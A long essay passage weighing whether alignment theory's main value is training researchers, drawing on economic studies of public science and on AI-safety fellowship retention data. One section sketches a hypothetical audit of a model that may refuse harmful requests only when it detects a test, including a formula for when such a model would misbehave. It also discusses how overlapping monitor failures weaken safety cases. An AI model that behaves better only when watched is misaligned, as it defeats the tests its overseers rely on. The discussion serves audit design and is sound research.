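These are very large increases in what the universities supply. The average firm has about 6,400 relevant dissertations, and one standard deviation is another 9,700, so the increase in the table means two and a half times as many PhDs. The table's 53 per cent gain in patents also assumes that the slope at the average stays constant over the whole increase. Applying the equation itself gives a gain of about 38 per cent, and a loss from university patents of about 25 per cent. Both effects have the same direction as in the table but are smaller.

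University patents reduce company research because they compete with it. A firm can license a university's invention instead of developing its own, or lose sales to a startup that sells the invention. Between 1986 and 2015 the stock of relevant university patents grew much faster than the supply of PhDs. By the study's estimate, the two changes together reduced company patenting by about 1.5 per cent a year. So the paper is good evidence that PhDs help established firms, but it doesn't show that university research as a whole does. The competition matters less for alignment theory, which produces theorems and hardly any patents.

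### What the PhD effect measures

In the economic model behind the study, more PhDs help firms by lowering scientists' wages. When universities train more chemists, for example, companies can afford to employ more of them and do more research. Firms would do this even if the chemists could have learned everything their doctoral research taught them in a good course. The study counts people but doesn't measure their skills, which Zellner's study of scientists in industry examines. It also doesn't examine whether the same people could have qualified more cheaply without basic research.

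The method matches 1,000 dissertations to each patent, so a firm with more patents tends to have more matched dissertations even if universities train nobody extra. A firm's own growth could therefore raise its count and make the firm seem to benefit from a growing supply of PhDs. Lagging the measure and controlling for the firm's past R&D reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Arora and colleagues tried two other measures, based on the mix of a firm's patents rather than their number. With PhDs sorted by broad scientific field, the coefficient for company patents was 0.433, somewhat higher than before. When they counted only dissertations that had been published as journal articles and cited in patents, it was 0.330. The first result is reassuring, but the second helps less, because a cited article is a publication, and its usefulness to firms may have little to do with hiring its author.

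With PhDs alone in the equation, the political correction raised their coefficient ninefold, from 0.024 to 0.215. Technological booms should have made the uncorrected figure too high, so one would expect the correction to lower it. Random errors in matching dissertations to firms could explain the rise, but so could an effect of agency budgets on firms that the study doesn't control for.

The benefit was larger for firms at the technological frontier, defined as the tenth of firms with the most novel patents in a given year. Their coefficient for PhDs was about 0.39, compared with 0.26 for other firms. In computing and software, the industry nearest to AI, the effect was much the same as elsewhere. According to the working paper, technology companies also do an increasing share of basic AI research themselves. Their share of papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10 per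 cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016. If frontier firms' larger benefit extends to AI, the companies building the most advanced systems are best placed to use well-trained people.

### How firm is the zero for papers?

The measure of relevant papers is much cruder than the measure of relevant PhDs. It treats mathematics as a single field, so a firm that needs one branch of statistics has the same relevant papers as a firm that needs number theory. A firm that hasn't published recently has no relevant papers, even if its engineers read many, which is why more than half of the yearly observations are zero. But Arora and colleagues still found no effect of papers on patents when they looked only at firms that publish, so the zeros can't fully explain that result.

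The estimated effect of papers also depends on which other variables are in the equation. With papers alone, the coefficient for company patents was small but positive, and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It lost significance when PhDs and university patents were added. With either of the study's alternative measures of PhDs, the effect of papers became clearly positive again. By the same linear calculation as in the table, an increase of one standard deviation in papers would then raise company patents by between 7 and 9 per cent, far less than the effect of PhDs.

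A more basic reason for caution is that the equation estimates what papers do for firms when the supply of PhDs and university patents stays the same. Students learn from papers, and university inventors build on them. If a published theorem leads to better dissertations and the graduates who wrote them then help a firm, the equation attributes the benefit to the PhDs. An estimate of zero therefore means that companies rarely make direct use of papers that nobody has developed further. Universities might still be unable to train useful PhDs without those papers.

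In slides with the same title as the working paper, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) report that the result didn't change when they allowed for delays of three, five and ten years, or when they counted only Nobel Prize-winning papers and the papers that cite them. They also found no effect when they took a paper's commercial potential into account. These checks used ordinary regressions without the political correction, so they can't rule out an effect that some other trend concealed. They do count against the simplest explanation for the result, that firms need a few more years to read the journals. The slides suggest that much academic knowledge is too abstract or undeveloped for firms to use, and that many companies have closed the research departments that once understood it.

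### The reviewers and the revised paper

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of working papers, released two evaluations in May 2025. In one of them, *Evaluation 1 of "The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D"* (2025), an anonymous economist judged that the effects were "not well-identified", meaning that the method doesn't reliably separate cause from correlation. The reviewer singled out two problems.

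One problem is "bad controls", variables that the cause under study can itself change. For example, the equation for patents controls for the firm's accumulated R&D spending. If a good supply of PhDs leads a firm to spend more on R&D, and that spending leads to patents, controlling for the spending hides part of the PhDs' benefit. Similarly, if papers improve the PhDs, controlling for PhDs hides part of the papers' benefit.

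The reviewer's other complaint is that the weights connecting each firm to federal budgets depend on the fields the firm chooses. A company that expects a technology to boom may move into it early, and will then have both heavy exposure to the agencies that fund that technology and many patents later on. The weights can therefore reflect firms' own expectations even if the congressional vote is purely political.

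The other reviewer was more favourable. Bournakis (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D"*, praised the detailed data on firms and thought that the many checks supported a causal reading. His main doubt was whether the political method had any clear advantage over a simpler one called difference-in-differences. That method compares the change over time in firms affected by some event, such as a sudden budget cut, with the change in unaffected firms. Its assumptions are easier to inspect, but a researcher has to find a suitable event. The authors replied in June 2025 in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*.

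*Management Science* had accepted the paper by April 2026 (Freeman News, *Research Notes*, 2026). The revised version, retitled *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, makes a more careful claim about papers. The 2023 version said that abstract advances in knowledge "elicit little or no response" from firms, while the revision reports little "direct contemporaneous response on average". The new wording allows that papers may still affect firms through other people's work, after a delay, or in particular cases.

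The revised abstract reports that papers bring stronger benefits in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. The evidence for the life sciences was thin in 2023, when papers did slightly more for firms' own publishing there than in other industries and slightly less for their patenting. The abstract still claims that PhD graduates raise corporate innovation. The study still gets its causal estimates from firms' exposure to agency budgets, so the worry about the weights remains relevant.

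These weaknesses affect the size of the estimates more than their ranking. The 53 per cent figure is doubtful, but PhDs have a larger effect on company patents than papers do in every version of the equation in the working paper.

### When funding changes

Arora and colleagues summarize several studies by other economists that track the effects of public research funding without trying to separate the role of papers from that of people. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that an extra $10 million of NIH grants in a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private firms. More than half of the patents resulting from the grants dealt with diseases other than the ones the money was meant for. Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied Department of Energy grants and found that for every patent a recipient produced, others who had received no grant produced three more. Knowledge clearly spreads beyond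 funded projects, but it may have travelled in papers, through people who changed jobs, or both.

A comparison between universities and national laboratories comes closer to separating the effects of people from those of publications. Both do publicly funded research and publish it, but universities also train large numbers of students. Tartari and Stern (2021) found that more funding for universities led to more new companies nearby, while more funding for national laboratories did not. Arora and colleagues suggest that the graduates may explain the difference. But the institutions differ in other ways too. Some national laboratories do secret work, and many are far from cities. The study also covers only nearby startups, so it would miss the benefits of papers used elsewhere. Even so, we would expect this result if research helps a local economy mainly through the people it trains. Economists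 who estimated the costs and benefits of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, also counted training among its largest benefits.

### Lost colleagues and lost journals

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings, though some departments escaped. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger used these events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. Losing scientists reduced a department's output more than bombing did, and the harm lasted for decades, while bombed departments recovered much sooner.

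Part of the loss occurs because a department with fewer scientists writes fewer papers. The people who left were also established researchers, some of them among the best in the world, so we can learn little from their departure about the value of an average new PhD. Waldinger also compared people with buildings, not with papers. But his result does show that a government can replace a laboratory faster than it can replace the scientists who worked there.

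The First World War provides a test of how access to papers affects research. The war interrupted the exchange of journals between the two sides, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on leading research at home. Those who had relied on research from the other side then published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. The decline was greatest among those who had relied on the very best foreign research.

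These scientists kept their training and skills, but their work still suffered. The boycott also ended conferences and visits, so some of the harm came from losing personal contact. The missing journals probably contributed too, so the study counts against any claim that trained people are enough by themselves.

This finding is compatible with the result for American companies because the two studies cover different readers. Scientists at the frontier use new papers all the time, while most companies make little use of them until someone has turned them into an invention or hired a person who understands them. Papers can therefore be essential to research yet have almost no direct effect on firms. The likely readers of a new theorem in alignment theory are other theorists, so a study of AI companies alone could miss most of its effect.

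The studies support treating people as a major route by which research produces benefits, and in the company data they are the largest beneficial route that anyone has measured. The studies give much weaker support for dismissing the papers, especially over long periods. Sumio Watanabe's book on singular learning theory appeared in 2009, but alignment researchers, most of whom had never studied under him, took up the theory in earnest only in the 2020s. An evaluation that stopped after ten years would have found no benefit to alignment from the book.

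## What skills alignment theory teaches and where they transfer

Arora and colleagues' count of PhDs shows that firms benefit from having trained people nearby, but not what those people learned. Pavitt's argument applies to alignment theory only if a few years of such work make someone better at other alignment work. Four kinds of later work are useful for checking this: testing what an AI model can do or tends to do (evaluation), searching a particular model for hidden faults (auditing), writing safety cases, and choosing which proposals to support as a funder or research manager. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

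No study appears to have followed alignment theorists into these jobs and measured how well they did. The closest evidence comes from people who left other fields of basic research.

### Astronomers and physicists in other jobs

Radio astronomy is a good test of Pavitt's idea because hardly any employer needs to know about distant galaxies. *Spin-Off from Basic Science* (Martin and Irvine, 1981) examined what the economy gained from British radio astronomy through new technology and the training of staff. Martin and Tang list it among the studies that put recruitment first. *Assessing the Impact of Basic Research on Society and the Economy* (Martin, 2007) cites it to support calling training "arguably the primary form of impact" of academic research. Martin adds that this impact is very difficult to quantify, so the ranking is an expert's judgement rather than a measured share.

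Radio astronomers work with receivers, computers and noisy signals, as many engineers in industry do. A firm that hires one may get a good engineer, even if it has no use for the person's knowledge of galaxies. Interpretability theorists are in a similar position because they experiment on neural networks, which AI companies build. Someone who works as Altair does, with mathematics books and no experiments, has more in common with a theoretical astronomer. Physics Today (1981) described four astronomers who had moved to industry, two of whom had written theoretical theses. One of the theorists and one of the observers still worked on projects with some connection to astronomy. These cases show that theorists can make the move, but four are too few to show how often it goes well.

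Zellner (2002), in *The Economic Effects of Basic Research*, tested hypotheses about the value of the different types of knowledge that scientists take to new jobs. He collected data from former employees of the Max Planck Society, one of Germany's main organisations for basic research. The scientists mainly transferred the knowledge behind complex problem-solving in basic research, and made less use of the latest theory. His related article, *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (2002), separates "propositional" knowledge, meaning statements about the world, from general procedures for solving problems. The free energy formula is propositional knowledge, while deriving a prediction from an idealised model and checking it on a real network is a procedure. On Zellner's evidence, the procedure is more likely to be useful in the next job.

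This supports Pavitt, but it does less to justify funding alignment theory in particular. Zellner thinks the procedures are valuable to firms because they are universal. If so, people can also learn them in chemistry or astronomy, and alignment theory needs some further advantage as training for alignment work.

An alignment theorist who starts auditing models stays much closer to the original subject than a physicist who joins an insurance company, and so may be able to use more specialised knowledge. A survey of former doctoral students in the biosciences at the University of Cambridge is consistent with this. Of the 65 who replied, 92 per cent found their transferable skills useful in their present work, and 85 per cent were still using their technical skills. About two-thirds had stayed in academic research or joined biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, where those techniques are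 likely to be useful.

Studies of people who leave research can show which skills they use afterwards, but not whether research taught them those skills, because many were already very able when they started. According to Times Higher Education, the consultant Pieda studied two groups of British PhD students in particle physics and astronomy and found that 60 per cent of the earlier group and 67 per cent of the later one had first-class degrees. An employer impressed by their problem-solving may be seeing talent they had before the PhD.

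Employers' complaints point to weaknesses that a good degree doesn't prevent. The Institute for Employment Studies, a British research organisation, reported that employers had no problems with the technical skills of physics postgraduates. Employers also valued problem-solving, communication and teamwork. According to Physics World, physicists scored highly on problem-solving, but employers called their communication and teamwork "problematic and often not well developed". They put this down partly to the PhD, which rewards an individual contribution to knowledge.

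Recent physics graduates noticed another gap, in programming. In a survey by SEPnet (2020), a network of university physics departments in south-east England, 69 per cent of physics PhD graduates had gone straight into roles outside academia, and about a third of those had gone into business technology. The graduates advised current students to learn to program properly. An agent foundations researcher could easily have both weaknesses, since much of the work is solitary and needs little code. Auditors usually work in teams, and a safety case has to persuade non-mathematicians.

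### The skills one at a time

The table breaks the training into five skills. It is based on what each task involves, since nobody has surveyed the people who do these jobs.

| Skill | Helps most with | Helps least with | Field that practises it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a vague worry into a definition | Designing evaluations, writing safety cases | Repeating an existing test on a new model | Agent foundations |
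| Finding counterexamples | Judging proposals, checking safety cases | Estimating how often a failure happens | Agent foundations |
| Proving | Checking the logic of a safety case | Most audits of present models | Both |
| Choosing problems | Judging proposals, planning audits | Routine testing | Both |
| Running experiments on models | Evaluations, audits | Judging purely mathematical proposals | Interpretability theory |

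Agent foundations gives people a lot of practice in turning vague concerns into precise definitions and checking those definitions against cases, as Demski and Garrabrant's survey shows. Suppose a company worries that its model might deceive users. To test for this, it needs a definition of deception. It might first define deception as making a statement that the model internally represents as false. That definition would count a novelist's assistant as deceptive when it writes dialogue for a lying character, but not a sales assistant that misleads customers with carefully chosen true statements. A better definition would refer to the false belief that the statement is likely to produce in the user. An evaluation based on the first definition could measure the wrong thing even if it ran without errors.

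The lying character and the truthful salesman are counterexamples, and finding them takes much less work than running a failed project. Suppose an applicant proposes to train a model by rewarding it whenever human readers approve of its explanations. A theorist might quickly object that the model could learn to write persuasive explanations instead of true ones. This objection shows only that the method can fail. Nearly every practical safety measure, including a door lock, has a counterexample, so a reviewer who rejects every method with a conceivable flaw will reject some that would have greatly reduced the risk. To decide whether a flaw is tolerable, the reviewer needs to know how often it occurs, and can rarely work that out by reasoning alone.

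Proofs are good at exposing what an argument assumes. Agent foundations researchers have studied a design called the quantilizer, which is meant to be safer than a system that always looks for the highest-scoring action. It starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the trusted source, so:

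expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If q is 1 per cent and the careful person would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. The proof is short, but it doesn't help with the difficult part, which is finding out whether the person's rate really is one in a million.

The same habit is useful for checking a safety case. Suppose a company runs two monitoring systems, each of which misses 5 per cent of harmful actions, and argues that only 0.25 per cent will get past both. This calculation assumes the monitors fail independently. If both miss the same actions, 5 per cent will get past them, twenty times as many. Someone used to proofs will probably notice the assumption, but measuring how much the failures overlap takes an experiment, and many audits consist almost entirely of such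 experiments.

Experience in choosing problems is more useful to a funder than to someone who repeats the same tests on every new version of a model. It also helps an audit team that has two weeks and far more suspicions than it can check. Theorists can be biased toward problems with neat answers, because these make better papers than messy problems that matter more. Interpretability theorists get feedback sooner, so they have a better chance of losing this bias.

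Experiments on models require statistics as well as programming. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million requests. A model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real users' requests. Interpretability theorists regularly face such questions in their research, whereas someone in agent foundations may understand the statistics but have little experience of how tests go wrong in practice.

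### Clear concepts or untested habits?

Defenders of agent foundations say that it identifies problems years before empirical researchers study them. Their example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people try hard to maximise it. They connect it with later experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a gridworld agent that was meant to reach the cheese headed for the top-left corner instead. Defenders also point out that much practical interpretability work responds to an older theoretical worry that future models might deceive the people who train them.

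Sceptics reply that the early work on Goodhart's law and deception was conceptual and contained little mathematics. Defenders think this view of the field is too narrow, and agent foundations as usually understood does include conceptual work. But the sceptics' point affects which skills a funder should expect to transfer. The examples suggest that the ability to describe a problem clearly has been useful, but they are much weaker evidence that years of practice in proving theorems have been.

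They are also examples of useful findings. An experimenter who read about Goodhart's law in an essay and then designed a test for it benefited from codified knowledge. To support the claim about training, its defenders would need to show that people who had worked on the theory designed better tests than equally able people who had only read about it.

Another of their arguments applies more directly to skills. A scientist who had a complete map of a mathematician's brain but had never heard of formal logic would struggle to discover its rules from the connections between neurons, even though the mathematician uses those rules every day. Someone who already knew the rules could at least look for them. Similarly, an auditor may need a good idea of what a goal or a plan is to recognise one inside a neural network. This is the best reason to think that agent foundations could help even with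 hands-on work. But it depends on the theory having found the right concepts, and an auditor with the wrong ones may find patterns that mean nothing.

Decision theory, the part of agent foundations that deals with how an agent should choose, often begins with an argument about consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar each time they swap a drink for one they prefer. If they start with tea, a trader can swap it for juice, the juice for coffee and the coffee for tea, so they end up with the same drink and three dollars less. Decision theorists conclude that a rational agent should rank its options consistently. With some further assumptions, they show that such an agent acts as if it were maximising the average value of a single score.

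The critics doubt that we can learn much from this about the systems people build. A language model may give different answers when a user rewords a question, so it may have no stable ranking for the theory to describe. Someone who has spent years proving theorems about agents with fixed goals may expect to find a goal in every model. The critics think the important question is which parts of a system's behaviour resemble an agent's, and that mathematics can't answer it without data.

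Decision theory can at least suggest an easy way to collect the data. To test whether a model has a stable ranking, an evaluator could take many sets of three outcomes and ask the model to choose between each pair in a set. The three choices can form eight patterns, two of which are circular, as with the drinks. A model that chose at random would therefore produce circles in 25 per cent of the sets, while a model with a stable ranking would produce almost none.

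But suppose the evaluator always lists the outcomes in alphabetical order, and the model picks whichever comes first. It will choose A over B, A over C, and B over C. These choices never form a cycle, so the model will seem to have stable preferences when it has none. An experienced experimenter would present each pair in both orders and see the model's choices change with the order. The theorist knew which property to look for, but theory doesn't teach the separate skill of avoiding this mistake.

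The two sides also disagree about what kind of science alignment theory will turn out to be. Some defenders compare it to early astronomy, in which people who wrongly believed that the planets moved in circles made more progress than anyone who thought the movements too complicated for a simple rule. The critics reply that planets are unusually simple, and that nobody has found an equation for what makes people happy or a company succeed. Nobody can settle this yet, but if minds are more like companies than planets, training that rewards elegant general laws may make people worse at auditing minds.

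### Two researchers audit the same model

In a hypothetical audit suited to both decision theory and interpretability theory, a language model has refused every harmful request in its tests. The auditors want to know whether it would also refuse in ordinary use, or whether it behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. The team has two new members, one from each field.

The decision theorist might start by asking when a model with bad aims would have a reason to misbehave. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that a request is a test. Suppose it gains g by misbehaving in real use and loses l if it misbehaves in a test. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if:

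(1 − p)g > pl, which means p < g / (g + l)

If the loss is nine times the gain, such a model misbehaves only when it thinks the chance of a test is below 10 per cent. From this short calculation, the team can infer that a thousand obvious tests would be worth very little and that it should put its effort into fewer tests that look like real use.

Decision theory doesn't tell the team how to write a realistic request. The decision theorist has to learn how much a model's answers change with small differences in wording, and how to check that the realistic requests aren't simply harder than the obvious ones. They also have to read many of the model's answers, which may show that it refuses because of certain trigger words and has no strategy at all. In that case, the calculation would be irrelevant.

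The interpretability theorist might look inside the network instead. A common method is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts something from the network's internal activity, such as whether a request is a test. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information that distinguishes tests from real requests, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses. To find out, the researcher can remove the signal the probe relies on and see whether the refusals change.

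Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, but only 60 per cent after a researcher removes its internal signal that it is being tested. The removal may simply have damaged the network, so a good experimenter would repeat the experiment, removing an unrelated signal of the same size instead. If refusals then stay at 97 per cent, the team has good evidence that the model behaves better when it detects a test. If they again fall to 60 per cent, the experiment shows only that interfering with the network makes the model work worse.

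Someone from interpretability theory is likely to know about this kind of control already. Work like the gridworld experiment has also prepared them for systems that pass their tests for the wrong reason. But they may not think much about what the model could gain from misbehaving, and so train the probe on tests that any model could distinguish from real use. They also have to adapt to much larger networks, and some of their favourite tools may not apply. The local learning coefficient, for example, is most informative when researchers track it through training, but an outside auditor may have access only to the finished model.

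The two would work well together, but the interpretability theorist could run useful experiments much sooner. The decision theorist would contribute most when the team planned the audit and when it judged whether the results justified its conclusions. If the team had no other experimenter and could hire only one of them, it should choose the interpretability theorist.

Working on interpretability theory probably does make people better at later alignment work. Researchers practise on neural networks, which auditors also examine, and they lose some bad habits when their predictions fail. The main doubt is whether experience with small networks transfers reliably to large ones.

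For agent foundations, the premise is plausible for designing evaluations, checking safety cases and judging proposals, but weak for the practical side of auditing. It also depends on how the researcher has worked. A student who had tried the preference test on a real model would soon have found the problem with the order of the options, and trying it would have taken only a few weeks away from theory. Martin and Tang warn that the experience students gain on industrial projects should not displace more general and lasting skills, and a much longer placement, such as a year spent running a company's standard tests, could easily do that.

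## Where people trained in alignment research have gone

The value of these skills to a donor who wants safer AI depends on retention, the share of trainees who later work on alignment. Most retention figures come from fellowships, which pay people to spend a few months on a research project with a mentor. Few fellows work on theory, so the evidence about theorists has to come from the histories of a few small organisations.

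### What MATS alumni report

MATS, an AI safety fellowship in Berkeley and London, surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it isn't aligned). Another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Only 1.4 per cent worked on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

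By these figures, 78 per cent of the respondents worked on alignment, but about 84 alumni didn't reply. The share among all alumni was 36 per cent if none of those 84 worked on alignment, 63 per cent if half did, and 90 per cent if all did. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78 per cent.

The figure for capabilities work, 1.4 per cent, is even less certain because it represents one person out of 72. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7.5 per cent. People who build more powerful models may also be reluctant to tell an AI safety programme about it. If eight of the alumni who did not respond did such work, the rate among all alumni was nearly 6 per cent.

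In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS counts 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety startups. A later call limits both figures to people who graduated before 2025, which is sensible because most fellows continue for 6 to 12 months after the initial 12 weeks. The 80 per cent figure covers a wider category than the similar 78 per cent figure from 2024. MATS also takes fellows in policy and governance, and a policy analyst or security engineer would presumably count without doing any alignment research.

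MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An analysis of the replies counts the benefits alumni attributed to the programme. It reads like an internal document for planning the next intake, but it names no author or publisher. Increased skill received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24, a mentor's reference 21, and individual support from staff 13. Skill was the most common single answer. The analysis concludes that alumni name skill less often than networks and credentials, which is true only if the CV, connections and reference are added together, for a total of 75 mentions.

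Which of these benefits alumni received matters for Pavitt's argument. A stronger CV helps one applicant get a job ahead of another but doesn't make the field better at its work. Connections are harder to classify, because knowing whom to ask can improve someone's research as well as their job prospects. The answers are also opinions, and people are poor judges of how much they would have learned elsewhere.

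The rest of this analysis may be unreliable. Its table of outcomes covers 106 people and implies that 95 per cent worked at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. At least three-quarters of the group would then have been in both categories at once. The accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more. Somebody probably miscoded the employers. The list of benefits is a simpler tally and may not have this problem, but it is hard to check without a named publisher.

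### A count from public profiles

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of missing survey replies by examining the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. He estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

This method has a similar bias. Clay could find only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and former fellows who now work in unrelated fields have less reason to mention it. He extracted the information with AI tools and judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He describes the result as a rough direction rather than a conclusion. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high.

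The result could depend on whether taking another fellowship counts as working in AI safety. Seventy-two people in the dataset did so afterwards. Some have presumably found jobs since, but others may still have been in training when Clay looked. If Clay counted all 72 as working in AI safety, counting none of them would lower the share from 80 to 69 per cent.

Adding up the results of different programmes also risks double counting. The nine fellowships' totals in Clay's table come to 665, which is 18 more than the number of alumni, presumably because some people attended two fellowships. MATS lists Simplex, a small research organisation, among the startups that its fellows co-founded, while PIBBSS, another fellowship, credits Simplex to its own alumni. These claims can both be true, but a funder who added the two lists would count Simplex twice.

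When a reader asked how many alumni worked for the companies that create the risks, Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent, around 30 people, were at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of these people may work in policy or office management and do nothing to make models more powerful. But the estimate also leaves out everyone on a safety team, although research that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better product. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how many alumni do capabilities work. Clay's data also can't show whether the fellowships caused any of these careers.

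### How few of these people did theory

Theorists are a small share of the people counted in all these figures. About a third of the people in Clay's dataset attended GovAI, Talos, IAPS or Tarbell, which train people for policy or journalism. Only 31 people, or 5 per cent, came from PIBBSS, the fellowship that does most to support basic research.

MATS has a theory track alongside four others, but the analysis of its survey breaks down the results only by cohort. A formula it describes for ranking applicants to the empirical track gives mathematics a weight of 7 per cent. According to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic. That half includes evaluations and interpretability of all kinds, so it is much broader than alignment theory.

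The overall share of a programme's alumni who stay in alignment can hide a very different share among theorists. If, to use invented figures, a tenth of the alumni trained in theory and 40 per cent of them stayed, compared with 84 per cent of the others, the programme would still report about 80 per cent. Theorists might instead stay more often than others, if people who choose such an abstract subject care unusually strongly about the problem. But they can stay only if someone is willing to pay them, and the recent history of agent foundations shows that funding can change quickly.

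### MIRI closes its theory team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its focus in 2013. By its own account, it shifted to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, although some staff continued with theory. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

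MIRI expected the team's members to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had no funding more than a month after losing his job, and that grant applications, job-hunting and discussions about closing the team had taken up much of his year. He had nevertheless decided to get back to his research. A survey that month could have classed him as an independent alignment researcher, along with people who had secure grants.

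The closure is also some evidence against the claim that people are the main output. If the team's general skills had been its most valuable product, MIRI could have kept the people and given them different work. Its leaders considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but rejected both options. This evidence is weak, because MIRI was turning towards public communication and policy, which are very different from proving theorems, and the researchers may not have wanted to change subject. An employer that needed auditors might have kept them.

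The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, is the other well-known theory nonprofit of that period. It works on "heuristic arguments", ways of estimating what a network will do from its internal mechanism, including behaviour too rare to show up in tests. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He had led practical alignment research at OpenAI before founding ARC, so his move is not a clear case of a theorist taking his skills into evaluation. ARC also started an evaluation team that later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. This shows that a theory organisation can start practical work, but not that its theorists went on to do it. By 2026 ARC's theory work was growing again.

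### Scientists who change fields

PIBBSS, which renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, has run fellowships since 2022 for researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and mathematics. *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan's review of the 2023 programme, reports that the typical fellow was a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc. PIBBSS is therefore better evidence on whether researchers trained in another basic science will move to alignment than on training researchers from scratch.

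The organisers initially worried that such people wouldn't stay. In an early review, PIBBSS reported no sign of this but thought it was largely too early to tell. It also argued that focusing on research output was a healthy way to bring about career changes as a side effect. This resembles the Sussex view that research projects produce skilled people as a by-product, although here the organisers intended the by-product.

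By 2023 Nora and Dusan were more confident, and wrote that the fellows' lasting commitment had positively surprised them. Former fellows had joined AI safety organisations such as Apart, entered other fellowships, or taught university courses on AI safety. These examples come from a group of 18 and don't give a retention rate. In a recruitment notice for winter 2026, PIBBSS counts "over 73 alumni" who have gone on to government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. This can't be turned into a rate without the total number of alumni, and the four categories cover most of the jobs a researcher is likely to take.

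The 2024 cohort is a better test because PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year lists all twelve fellows with their projects. By the definitions used here, five clearly worked on alignment theory. Magdalena Wache developed mathematics for describing cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. Mateusz Bagiński examined concepts of mind and agency. Jan Bauer and Wesley Erickson studied how networks learn, and Yevgeny Liokumovich derived terms of the free energy formula that the usual approximation leaves out.

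PIBBSS reports what came next for only one of these five. Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, planned to keep working with interpretability researchers and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. If he does supervise them, one fellowship will have led to the training of several more people. But he already had his mathematical skills from a career in another field, and PIBBSS helped him find an alignment problem that suited them. PIBBSS also says that several fellows, whom it doesn't name, found ways to continue their research, so the other four may well have stayed in alignment research.

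### From Timaeus to Resolution

At least one theory group has moved towards evaluation without anyone changing jobs. Timaeus, the nonprofit behind most of the alignment work on singular learning theory, began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025, according to its review of the previous year, it had eight people and about $2.5 million. It spent its first year testing the theory on small networks and adapting the methods to models with billions of parameters, then began two applied projects with AISI. One was meant to find out whether the theory could distinguish a model that passes a test by memorising answers from one that has learned the underlying skill, which would be useful to evaluators.

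In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and members of AISI's alignment team started a much larger nonprofit, Resolution. Four of its seven named founders came from Timaeus and three from AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the money is certain and the rest depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Demski could find no funding for theory in the summer of 2024, but two years later Resolution alone wanted dozens of researchers, some of them theorists. A retention rate for theorists would therefore depend heavily on the year it was measured.

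Resolution plans to hire experienced people and doesn't currently intend to recruit or develop anyone who needs substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and says that a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new teams already makes it hard to spend the money available. Over the next few years, Coefficient Giving's grant will pay mainly for findings and the time of researchers who are already skilled. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes the grant as Coefficient Giving's largest ever in AI safety, so even a large grant for alignment theory may pay for little training.

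Work on theory can also speed up AI capabilities without anyone taking a job in capabilities work, because an AI company could read the papers. When Timaeus launched, it warned that progress in singular learning theory might speed up capabilities. Career data would not show any such harm, just as they do not show the benefits of papers that safety researchers read.

### Five authors of one paper

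Success stories about individual alumni are hard to interpret because programmes choose which ones to tell. Looking at a group with a fixed membership, such as the author list of a paper that MIRI supported in 2019, avoids this problem.

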